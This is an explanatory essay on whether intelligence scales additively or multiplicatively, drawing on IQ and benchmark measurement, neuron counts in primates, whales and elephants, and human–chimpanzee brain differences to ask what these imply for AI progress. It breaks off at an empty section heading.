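# Whether Intelligence Scales Additively or Multiplicatively, and What Brain Comparisons Imply for AI

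## What would it mean for intelligence to add up or to multiply?

The scaling of intelligence is how a mind's abilities depend on what goes into it, which is nerve cells for a brain and computation and data for an AI system. Researchers study it by comparing species, people and computer programs. AI forecasters have used the same comparisons to estimate how quickly machines might go from performing poorly to outperforming every human, and their estimates depend heavily on whether the ingredients of intelligence add or multiply. It is less obvious what adding and multiplying mean for minds than for lengths or sums of money.

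Much of the debate goes back to a drawing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, intelligence seems to range from what Yudkowsky called the "village idiot" to Albert Einstein. The drawing shows a longer line, with a mouse near the left end, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost touching. The line continues to the right toward minds far beyond any human one. Yudkowsky justified the spacing by anatomy. Einstein's brain and the village idiot's have the same parts and differ at most by "engine tweaks", whereas both differ much more in design from the chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. The two may not have disagreed about any fact. Yudkowsky meant the line to measure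 distance between brain designs, Hofstadter may have been thinking of achievements, and the drawing has no units to show which it measures.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander at first found the argument convincing. If it holds, an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach the level of the average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein the day after. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander began to doubt it, because programs for chess and other tasks had taken decades to go from mediocre human performance to the best. He suggests that people may play chess on brain hardware that evolved for something else, like a slow calculator built out of blocks inside a video game, and may differ widely in how much of that hardware's power they can use. But human drivers also vary a great deal, and driving uses abilities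 that the brain did evolve for. Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and their average happens to fall within the human range, though Alexander thought it odd that this would happen so often.

That left the possibility that the human range, from ordinary people to the best in the world, really is wide. Alexander imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gains a fixed number of points a year would take eighteen times as long to get from chimpanzee to Einstein as from mouse to chimpanzee. An AI that doubles its score at regular intervals would take only a little over three times as long. So even on a scale where the human range is wide, an AI could pass through it slowly or fairly quickly, depending on the kind of progress.

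Alexander used the encephalization quotient as a real measure. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* defines it as a species' average brain mass divided by the mass that a general formula for brain size predicts for that species.

| Step | Quotients | Gap by subtraction | Gap by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Chimpanzee to human | 2.5 to 7.5 | 5 | 3 |

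The step from chimpanzee to human is the larger one by subtraction but the smaller one by ratio. Alexander did not know which comparison to use. One reader proposed logarithms, and another replied that this amounts to using ratios. A base-ten logarithm counts factors of ten, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the original numbers. Arithmetic alone cannot settle which gap matters, because the quotient measures brain tissue and we would still need to find out how ability changes with brain tissue.

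### Three questions behind the two words

Intelligence scales additively with an input if equal added amounts of that input bring equal gains, so a billion more neurons help a large brain as much as a small one. Under logarithmic returns, each multiplication of the input by the same factor brings the same gain, so going from one billion neurons to ten billion helps as much as going from ten billion to a hundred billion. The usual measure of an AI system's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which many writers compare to the synapses that connect neurons. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, according to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Beren Millidge describes the typical pattern in neural networks as a power law with poor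 returns, in which doubling the parameters or the data does not double performance.

Training computation is the other common input. Because methods also improve, analysts often speak of effective compute, which counts gains from better algorithms as if they came from more computation. A system trained with ten times the computation of its predecessor, using methods twice as efficient, has twenty times the effective compute.

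The words "add" and "multiply" can also describe how the components of ability combine within one mind. In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, tickybob (2025) asked how many orders of magnitude of computation separate people, and one reader replied with two models. In one, intelligence is the sum of many factors, such as brain volume and the number of synapses per neuron, and a strong factor makes up for a weak one. In the other, intelligence is the product of these factors, so one factor close to zero makes intelligence very low, and a gain in any factor makes gains in the others worth more. Across a population, sums of many small independent factors produce a bell curve, while products produce a lopsided distribution with a long tail of very high values.

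There are also positions between adding and multiplying. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a family of averages to an AI system's scores in different domains, with a single setting for how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If a system scores 0.9 on memory and 0.1 on planning, its arithmetic mean, which is based on a sum, is 0.5, and its geometric mean, which is based on a product, is 0.3. The harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low scores, is 0.18, and a strict bottleneck rule, which takes the lowest score, gives 0.1. The same system could therefore be rated halfway to general intelligence or only a tenth of the way, depending on the rule.

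Finally, the contributions of separate minds may or may not add up. An online discussion entitled *In your view, who would contribute more to science* compares 1,000 Einsteins with 10,000 average scientists. If scientific contributions sum, the Einsteins win only if each contributes more than ten average scientists do. If some discoveries are beyond the ability of average scientists, no number of them will make those discoveries.

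Suppose that each scientist has a 1% chance of solving a problem. A hundred independent attempts raise the chance that somebody succeeds to 63%, and three hundred raise it to 95%. Now suppose that the problem has ten steps and that a scientist has a 10% chance at each. The chance of getting all ten right in one go is one in ten billion, so even a whole profession would almost certainly fail. But if colleagues can check each step before starting the next, they need only about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in total. How well adding more people can make up for a lack of talent therefore depends a good deal on whether the work divides into steps that people can check separately.

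### Why IQ cannot settle the matter

An intelligence quotient is nearly useless for such questions because it records a person's position in a ranking. Test makers convert raw scores into ranks within a reference group, then convert the ranks into positions on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population. About two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average, here between 85 and 115. As Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, a score of 130 places someone in the top 2% but does not mean that person is 30% smarter than someone at 100.

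Suppose five people can solve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 puzzles an hour, and five others can solve 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A test normed on each group separately gives the same five IQs, because IQ depends only on rank within the group. IQ scores therefore can't show whether abilities in a population rise by addition or by multiplication. For the same reason, the bell curve of IQ scores is no evidence that the components of intelligence sum, since test makers convert ranks into scores that fit a bell curve.

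Specialists disagree on whether IQ scores hold any information beyond rank. Riot IQ, a company that sells an IQ test, holds that the step from 80 to 90 equals the step from 110 to 120. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, hold that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning they give only an order. The 10 centimetres between 70 and 80 are the same amount of length as the 10 between 105 and 115, but nobody has shown that IQ points are equal in this way. Nor is a standard deviation a unit like the centimetre, since it only describes how spread out a particular group's scores are. I think the critics have the stronger argument, given how the scores are produced.

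The way IQ scores are derived favours the critics. Even if Riot IQ were right, equal steps in IQ could still be equal steps in the logarithm of some output, so addition and multiplication would be just as hard to tell apart.

The general intelligence factor, or *g*, does not provide a zero or a unit either. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that children who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians extract *g* as the common factor from such correlations, which show only which abilities go together. Haier stresses that a test score only estimates *g*. A test can also rank only those who can take it, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out, so it cannot rank mice. For an AI system, a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large improvement even though it looks trivial on a scale made for people.

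Some outputs do have real units. Twenty papers are twice as many as ten, and one hour is half as long as two. Haier reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed measuring mental speed in milliseconds for this reason. For such outputs, we can ask whether a tenfold increase in some input multiplies the result by ten, doubles it, or adds a fixed amount. The answer may well differ between outputs.

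### Ability as an S-curve

Item response theory, the statistical method behind many modern tests, works with one such output: the chance of a correct answer. It describes that chance by an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the same steepness for every question, and the two-parameter version lets it vary. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a steepness of 1, one more unit of ability raises it to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. The percentage rises by less each time, but each added unit of ability multiplies the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by about 2.7.

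The answers don't require measuring ability with θ. If s = e^θ and d = e^b, then with a steepness of 1 the formula becomes P = s / (s + d). This version fits the same answers equally well, but adding a fixed amount to θ now means multiplying s by a fixed factor.

Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with an opponent in place of a question. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 points to an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Only the difference between ratings has a defined meaning, so a rating of 2,400 does not mean that a player is twice as good as one rated 1,200.

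Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied an S-curve of this type to AI. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the fit unchanged, as does stretching the whole scale and flattening the curves to match, so the researchers had to choose a zero and a unit by convention. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version, uses a different convention, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). These scores resemble IQ scores only superficially, but the same caution about ratios applies to them.

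Ho and colleagues then compared their scale with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR that has a real unit. It is the length of the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human would need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes it as a way of expressing a unitless ability in terms that people can interpret. Capability closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and by the fitted formula, that gap of 1.05 units corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long. The same models therefore show a steady climb when plotted by capability and explosive growth when plotted by task length.

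In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) goes further and tries to build a scale with a true zero. He measures the difficulty of a puzzle, such as continuing a sequence, by the search needed to find the rule behind it. The measure adds the length of the rule's shortest description, in bits, to the logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry it out. Each extra bit doubles the search. Across twelve AI models, performance fell as difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), which is encouraging for a measure that needs no human scores, though the puzzles cover only one kind of thinking. The choice between adding and multiplying remains even on this scale, because a difficulty of 20 bits is twice a difficulty of 10 bits but represents 1,024 times as much search.

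### What each answer would suggest about AI

If effective compute grows tenfold every year, a useful output proportional to it grows a thousandfold in three years. If the output instead grows with the logarithm of compute, it rises by the same amount each year. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, develops the logarithmic case using item response theory. The success rate on a typical IQ question rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, while the same rise on a typical AI benchmark takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute. Equating the two gives roughly 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. At 50 points, an AI would need about eighteen more orders of magnitude of effective compute to go from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000, if such a score means anything.

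The matching is ingenious but rather loose, because people and machines were asked different questions. The post acknowledges that nobody has properly run the direct experiment. One reader also objected that benchmark designers choose how difficult their tests are and discard those that models have mastered, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

Logarithmic returns in ability do not by themselves mean slow change in the world. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, and has called the economic value of steadily rising intelligence "super-exponential in nature". If ability is the logarithm of compute, and each added unit of ability multiplies value by a fixed factor, then the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and value is compute raised to some power k. If k is 1, ten times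 the compute yields ten times the value. If k is one half, the same gain in value takes a hundred times the compute. Altman's "super-exponential" is a stronger claim, which implies that value eventually grows faster than any fixed power of compute. Compute and value both have units, so the relationship between them can be studied without settling the dispute about the shape of the ability scale.

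How the components of intelligence combine affects whether progress looks smooth. If they add, an AI with excellent memory and poor planning still has some intelligence, and each improvement raises the total a little. If they multiply, the weakest component limits the whole, and improving it can reveal strengths that previously had little visible effect. Success on tasks with many steps is multiplicative. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

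Whether minds add up matters in practice because AI can be copied. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers 20 million copies of an AI, each running at 200 times human speed, and multiplies the two figures to get the labour of 4 billion parallel workers. If minds add up, a company with enough chips could get superhuman output from AI of human quality. Otherwise, most of the copies would be redundant, and the quality of the best single model would matter more. The analysis also compares two measures of quality, rank among human professionals and standard deviations above their average. Its author leans toward standard deviations because ranks seem to understate gains at the top of the human range and beyond.

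### The objection that intelligence is not a quantity

Some critics reject the premise that intelligence is a quantity. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) relies on a criterion from the psychologist Joel Michell: an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, as two metres consist of one metre and another. Michell accused psychologists of assigning numbers to intelligence without first establishing that it has this structure. Brock draws a comparison with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which, so that equal steps in rank are not equal steps in hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted by the news site ThePrint, likewise dismissed the idea that intelligence is a substance people have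 in varying amounts, calling it a "folk idea" common among AI researchers.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the fullest case against a single scale of intelligence. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that there are countless goals and environments, and that for any way of weighting them to produce one number, another that is about as plausible would rank minds differently. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, and they note that plotting intelligence as an exponential curve assumes it can be measured on a single scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes an opposing group, intelligence realists, who hold that one universal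 process underlies all intelligence. They take the improvement of larger models across many different tasks as a sign that the models are converging on that process.

The objection weakens the drawing of the mouse and Einstein more than it weakens questions about particular outputs, because hours, odds and published papers are quantities whatever intelligence turns out to be. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares themselves accept much of the objection in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer no, but add that humans still far outclass chimpanzees and that machines could come to outclass humans in the same way. That reply requires only that minds can be ranked. The drawing also placed the village idiot close to Einstein and far from the chimpanzee, and a ranking alone cannot support that spacing.

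## Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Yudkowsky put the chimpanzee far from both the village idiot and Einstein because he thought its brain differed from theirs in design. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has a simpler explanation. She argues that a human brain has roughly as many neurons as any primate brain of its size would have, and that humans outclass other animals mainly because this number is so large. Researchers can check the first claim by counting cells, but the second is much harder to test. If both claims are right, the change from chimpanzee to human was largely one of scale, and about three times as many neurons was enough to produce it.

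### How to count the cells in a brain

For decades, textbooks gave the human brain 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that she and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists where these numbers came from, and none could name an original source.

In stereology, the older way of counting, researchers count the cells inside small frames on a sample of thin tissue slices and scale up to the whole brain. The result depends on where the frames fall, because neurons are much denser in some places than in others. Collins, Turner and colleagues, in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, found high densities in the primary sensory areas and an unexpectedly dense patch near the front.

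Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a different method in 2005, the isotropic fractionator, which destroys the brain's structure to count its cells. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The researchers cut the brain into pieces, weigh each piece and grind it in detergent until only a suspension of loose cell nuclei remains. They add a dye that makes the DNA in the nuclei glow, shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count those in four tiny samples and multiply up to the full volume. An antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells were neurons. For example, if 50 millilitres of liquid contain 2 million nuclei per millilitre and 40% of the nuclei bind the antibody, the piece of brain had 100 million cells, 40 million of them neurons.

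By this method, an average human brain has 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most closely tied to reasoning, and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back that helps coordinate movement. The usual figure for a chimpanzee, 28 billion, is a prediction from the size of its brain and not a count, according to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). For the chimpanzee's cortex, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues list a measured value of 6 to 7 billion. Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain and about two and a half times as many in the cortex.

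The often-repeated human figure of about 86 billion neurons is less certain than it seems. The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it rests on the brains of four men. From their average and spread, he calculates that the true average for men could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but that may not explain the difference, since the lightest of the five had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest had 63 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure, stressing how difficult such work on human brains is, but advised caution in using it. Counts for the cortex vary at least as much. The review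 *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

These doubts don't change the comparison with chimpanzees much. If humans average between 61 and 99 billion neurons and chimpanzees average 28 billion, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many, and no plausible correction would raise that to ten times.

### Why a rodent could not have a human number of neurons

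Within a group of related species, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to some power. Herculano-Houzel reports a power of 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates, so ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only 11 times as heavy. This is because the average neuron, including all its branches, gets larger as rodent brains gain neurons but stays about the same size in primates.

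This is why two brains of similar mass can have very different numbers of neurons. The capybara, a rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. The capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams but has 3.7 billion.

Scaling up the capybara brain also gives an estimate of what a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 54 times the capybara's 1.6 billion. If rodent brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55, the brain would weigh a little over 480 times the capybara's 75 grams, or about 36 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's equation gives 35 kilograms, several times the mass of the largest known whale brain. The exact weight is unreliable because the calculation extends the rule far beyond any living rodent. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fit a broader range of non-primate mammals with a power of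 1.29, and their equation gives about 6 kilograms for a brain with 86 billion neurons. Their equation for primates gives 1.6 kilograms, close to a real human brain's weight.

Herculano-Houzel fitted the primate rule without human data, and it predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms. The human count of 86 billion is 92% of that. The prediction for a rodent brain of the same mass is only 12 billion. Lent's lower count for women, 67 billion, does not change the result much. Their brains averaged 1.29 kilograms, for which the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons.

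The human cortex fits the primate pattern less closely. A typical primate brain of human size should have 25 billion cortical neurons, but humans have about 16 billion. The human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals.

Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, found that the brains of these great apes follow the primate pattern too. Gorillas weigh at least as much as people but have brains a third the size, and the paper suggests that the apes' bodies are what is unusual. This is a problem for the encephalization quotient that Alexander used, whose formula predicts brain mass from body mass. A species' quotient can fall just because it evolves a bigger body. Capuchins have much higher quotients than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on cognitive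 tests.

### Elephants, whales and birds

The total number of neurons doesn't determine ability, or elephants would be far ahead of humans. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in one African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had only 5.6 billion neurons, despite having twice the mass of a human cortex.

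| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 28 billion (predicted) | 6–7 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 33 billion (predicted) | 8–9 billion (estimated) |
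| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |

In 2009 Herculano-Houzel calculated that an elephant brain built like a rodent's would have 23 billion neurons in all, and in a later chapter she predicted that humans had more neurons than any other animal. The elephant count refuted that version of the hypothesis, and she and her colleagues then concluded that the number in the cortex, rather than the total, is what matters. Changing the measure after a failed prediction deserves some suspicion, but they had a reason for it. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, whereas the elephant has 45. The researchers suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons process signals from the trunk or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The 2009 calculation had also put the elephant's cortex at only about 3 billion neurons, which was too low but correctly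 placed it well below the human cortex.

Neuron counts from whales then cast doubt on the revised version. Studies using stereology had reported about 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion in the pilot whale. If the last figure were right, a pilot whale would have over twice as many cortical neurons as a person. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues checked the minke whale figure by dividing the cortex from half of one whale's brain into 148 blocks and dissolving them all. Doubling their count gave 3.2 billion neurons, about a quarter of the earlier estimate.

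They blame the earlier result on sparse sampling. The stereologists had examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, or less than one per counting frame. The two methods give roughly similar counts for glial cells, which are far more common in whale tissue and so easier to sample. That makes a fault in the new count less likely. But the evidence comes from a single animal, and the only challenge to the pilot whale's supposed 37 billion neurons is a prediction of 3 billion from its brain mass. Herculano-Houzel, who co-wrote the study, has defended the importance of cortical neurons for years, so a count of a pilot whale's brain by another group would be particularly useful.

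Crows and parrots raise the opposite problem, because they behave intelligently with very small brains. Neuron counts clearly account for this better than brain mass does, since birds pack many neurons into the pallium, the part of their brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues place the minke whale roughly level with macaws, large parrots, in neuron count, though its brain is vastly heavier.

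The table that accompanies the whale count lists 1.7 billion cortical neurons for both the giraffe and the rhesus monkey, and 1.1 billion for the capuchin. Herculano-Houzel argued against brain size as the explanation for intelligence partly because monkeys are obviously more flexible than hoofed animals such as cows and horses, whose brains are larger. If giraffes are mentally closer to cows than to monkeys, the number of cortical neurons cannot fully explain the difference either. The comparison casts doubt on the neuron explanation but doesn't refute it, because the giraffe was a juvenile and nobody seems to have given giraffes and monkeys the same broad set of tests.

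Neurons may also differ in how much each can do. Minke whale neurons have shorter branches and fewer contact points for incoming signals than giraffe neurons. They also contain a protein involved in producing heat, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that they may spend much of their energy keeping the brain warm in cold water. A billion whale neurons might therefore contribute less than a billion monkey neurons, a difference that a simple count would not show.

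### Do the counts predict behaviour?

The best-known test within primates is a meta-analysis, a pooled study of earlier experiments, by Deaner and colleagues (2007). Herculano-Houzel reports that it found absolute brain size predicted the cognitive abilities of non-human primate species better than either relative brain size or the encephalization quotient. This is good evidence against judging brains relative to body size. It provides little evidence on whether neuron count or brain mass matters more, because a primate species with twice as many neurons also has about twice as much brain mass.

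To separate them, researchers have to compare different groups of animals, and the behavioural evidence for those comparisons is weaker. Herculano-Houzel calls the superiority of monkeys over hoofed animals "anecdotally evident", and her comparison of capuchins with capybaras relies on general descriptions of how the animals live. A fair test would need equally motivated animals and a task that suits a monkey's hands, an elephant's trunk and a crow's beak equally well.

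Tests of self-control are one attempt at such a comparison. MacLean and colleagues used them across many species in 2014. Elephants have difficulty with these tests, and in Nautilus' *The paradox of the elephant brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that they may have too few neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to solve this kind of problem. That would fit the cortical hypothesis, but an animal could fail one task for many other reasons, such as poor eyesight or a lack of interest in the reward.

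*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) is more sceptical of the overall evidence. It describes the data as noisy and the evidence for an outstanding role of neuron counts as ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group. It adds that if more neurons improve performance, the effect should also appear within a species. Experiments with guppies bred for different brain sizes support this prediction, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. The human evidence, which relies on indirect measures of neuron number, suggests a moderate influence that differs between the sexes.

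Herculano-Houzel would not expect much from comparisons within a species. Brain size varies by perhaps 10 to 50% among members of one species but by a factor of about 100,000 among mammals, and the two kinds of variation may have different causes. In her preliminary work on rats of the same age, larger brains did not have more neurons. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that we cannot use the cross-species pattern to infer what a few billion extra neurons would do for a person.

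Ranking species by cortical neuron count gives a rough order that looks right in several places where ranking by brain mass looks wrong. It puts humans above whales and elephants, gorillas above capuchins, and capuchins above capybaras. It is less reliable for finer distinctions and for animals whose neurons differ in form, and it doesn't measure how far apart two species are in intelligence.

The missing distances in ability between species matter for whether intelligence scales additively or multiplicatively. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, a ratio of roughly 9 to 3 to 1. If ability grows in proportion to neurons, the step from gorilla to human is three times as large as the step from baboon to gorilla. If returns are logarithmic, the steps are equal. She favours a third possibility,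 that ability rises exponentially because neurons work in combinations, perhaps with thresholds beyond which new abilities appear. In that case, the step from gorilla to human could be enormously larger than the step from baboon to gorilla.

No experiment on these species has measured ability in a way that could distinguish between the three. The argument from combinations is also incomplete. The number of possible patterns among neurons grows very rapidly as neurons are added, but the number of useful patterns may not grow at the same rate. A large cortex also cannot connect every neuron to every other neuron.

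### The price of extra neurons

A brain's energy use, at least, is additive in its neurons. Herculano-Houzel found that the average neuron uses about the same amount of energy in a mouse, a monkey and a human, regardless of the neuron's size. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so a chimpanzee's brain needs about 170 kilocalories a day and a human's needs 516, which is a quarter of the human body's total energy use.

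A great ape eating raw plants would have difficulty getting an additional 350 kilocalories because it already spends much of its day feeding. *In the Light of Evolution* argues that it could not easily find the time to eat enough to support both a large body and a brain of human size. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking lifted this limit for human ancestors by letting them get more energy from food in less time.

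Wiring is harder to scale. If a growing cortex kept the same degree of connection among its neurons, its volume would rise as the number of neurons to the power of 4/3, so tripling the neurons would more than quadruple the volume. Primates avoid most of this growth by connecting their neurons more sparsely over long distances and adding mostly local connections. The number of neurons that send a fibre into the white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows only as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.84, so tripling the neurons multiplies the long-distance connections by about 2.5.

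Signals also travel further in brains with more neurons. The average length of white matter fibres grows as the number of neurons to the power of 0.24, or about 30% for a threefold increase. Their average thickness hardly changes, and thickness largely determines how fast a signal travels, so the average delay should also rise by about 30%. Thicker fibres would carry signals faster but take up more room. The added delay may partly explain why an earlier comparison by Roth and Dicke (2005) found that intelligence across species was associated with conduction speed as well as the number of cortical neurons.

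Finally, a larger brain may take longer to train. In *From generative AI to the brain*, the physicist Gros (2025) borrows a relationship from artificial neural networks, in which the computation needed for training grows as the square of the network's size. He reasons that if a normal human brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take 60. The larger brain would end up more capable, but networks often improve slowly for most of their training, so a person with such a brain might lag behind other people for the first 40 or 50 years. Natural selection would be unlikely to favor such a long delay.

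Gros offers this as a hypothesis, and the figure of 60 years is probably too high even on his own assumptions. Under the square rule, a brain with twice as many neurons would need four times as much total computation, but it would also do about twice as much each year because its neurons all work at once. Childhood would therefore last twice as long, or 30 years.

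## Did the step from chimpanzee to human need a new algorithm?

Human brains have three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, but they also differ in their wiring, in their individual cells and in how they grow. Some of these differences might amount to a better algorithm, meaning a way of processing information that gets more ability from the same amount of tissue. If so, a chimpanzee brain enlarged to human size would still be much less capable than a human one, and we could learn little about what scale alone can do from comparing the two species.

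Nobody can observe a brain's algorithms directly, so researchers look for signs of them in anatomy. A connection or type of cell that chimpanzees lack would count as a new design, while more or less of something they already have would count as a changed setting. This distinction is limited because two artificial neural networks with the same layout can have very different abilities if training gave their connections different strengths, and a scan would not show a similar difference between two brains.

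### Long-range wiring

The most detailed comparison of the wiring comes from Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Chimpanzee Brainnetome Atlas reveals distinct connectivity and gene expression profiles*. They used scans that trace nerve fibres in 46 chimpanzees to divide the cortex into 200 regions and the deeper parts of the brain into 44. They reconstructed 45 fibre tracts that chimpanzees and humans share, and described each region by how strongly it connects to each tract. For every human region, they found the chimpanzee region with the most similar profile and recorded how much the two profiles differed.

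Human brain areas for vision and movement have close counterparts in the chimpanzee. Differences in wiring are greatest in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. They are also large in parts of the parietal and frontal lobes that combine information from many sources. The regions with the most distinctive wiring are not the ones that expanded most in humans. The correlation between distinctiveness and expansion was 0.057, indistinguishable from zero.

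This is evidence against the idea that the human brain is just a chimpanzee brain with some areas enlarged. It is weaker evidence for a new design, because the method starts from tracts that both species have and can only detect a different mix of old connections. Comparing two species also cannot show which of them changed, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Some of the rewiring may still be a side effect of overall size. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares 14 primate species whose brains span a 350-fold range in size. In larger brains, long-range connections are sparser, signals pass through more intermediate stops, neighbouring regions form tighter clusters, and the left and right halves differ more in their wiring. Some of the human peculiarities that Wang and colleagues found are also left-right differences, for instance in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and any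 primate brain of our size might have some of these. The near-zero correlation does not rule this out, because an effect of the whole brain's size need not be strongest in the regions that grew most.

The arcuate fasciculus, the tract people most often connect with language, links the temporal and frontal lobes. *Evolutionary signatures in deep white matter architecture* reports that it is larger in humans than in chimpanzees and more skewed toward the left hemisphere. But chimpanzees have the tract too, and its strength seems to change fairly easily in evolution. According to *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans*, the tract's connection to one part of Broca's area, a frontal region important for speech, is weak in macaques, stronger in marmosets and strongest in humans. Marmosets have much smaller brains than macaques. The strength of this connection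 looks like something evolution can adjust, and a monkey can evidently have a stronger one without being especially intelligent.

The proportions of the cortex changed as well. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that Broca's area and the front of the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, are six times larger in humans than in chimpanzees, while the primary areas for vision, touch and movement are about the same size. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found that the frontal lobe outgrows the rest of the brain across monkeys and apes generally. An enlarged frontal lobe is therefore part of normal primate scaling, which counts against Yudkowsky's use of the prefrontal cortex's fast growth to argue that size was not the main cause. A sixfold increase in particular areas may well exceed that trend, though.

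### Synapses and ion channels

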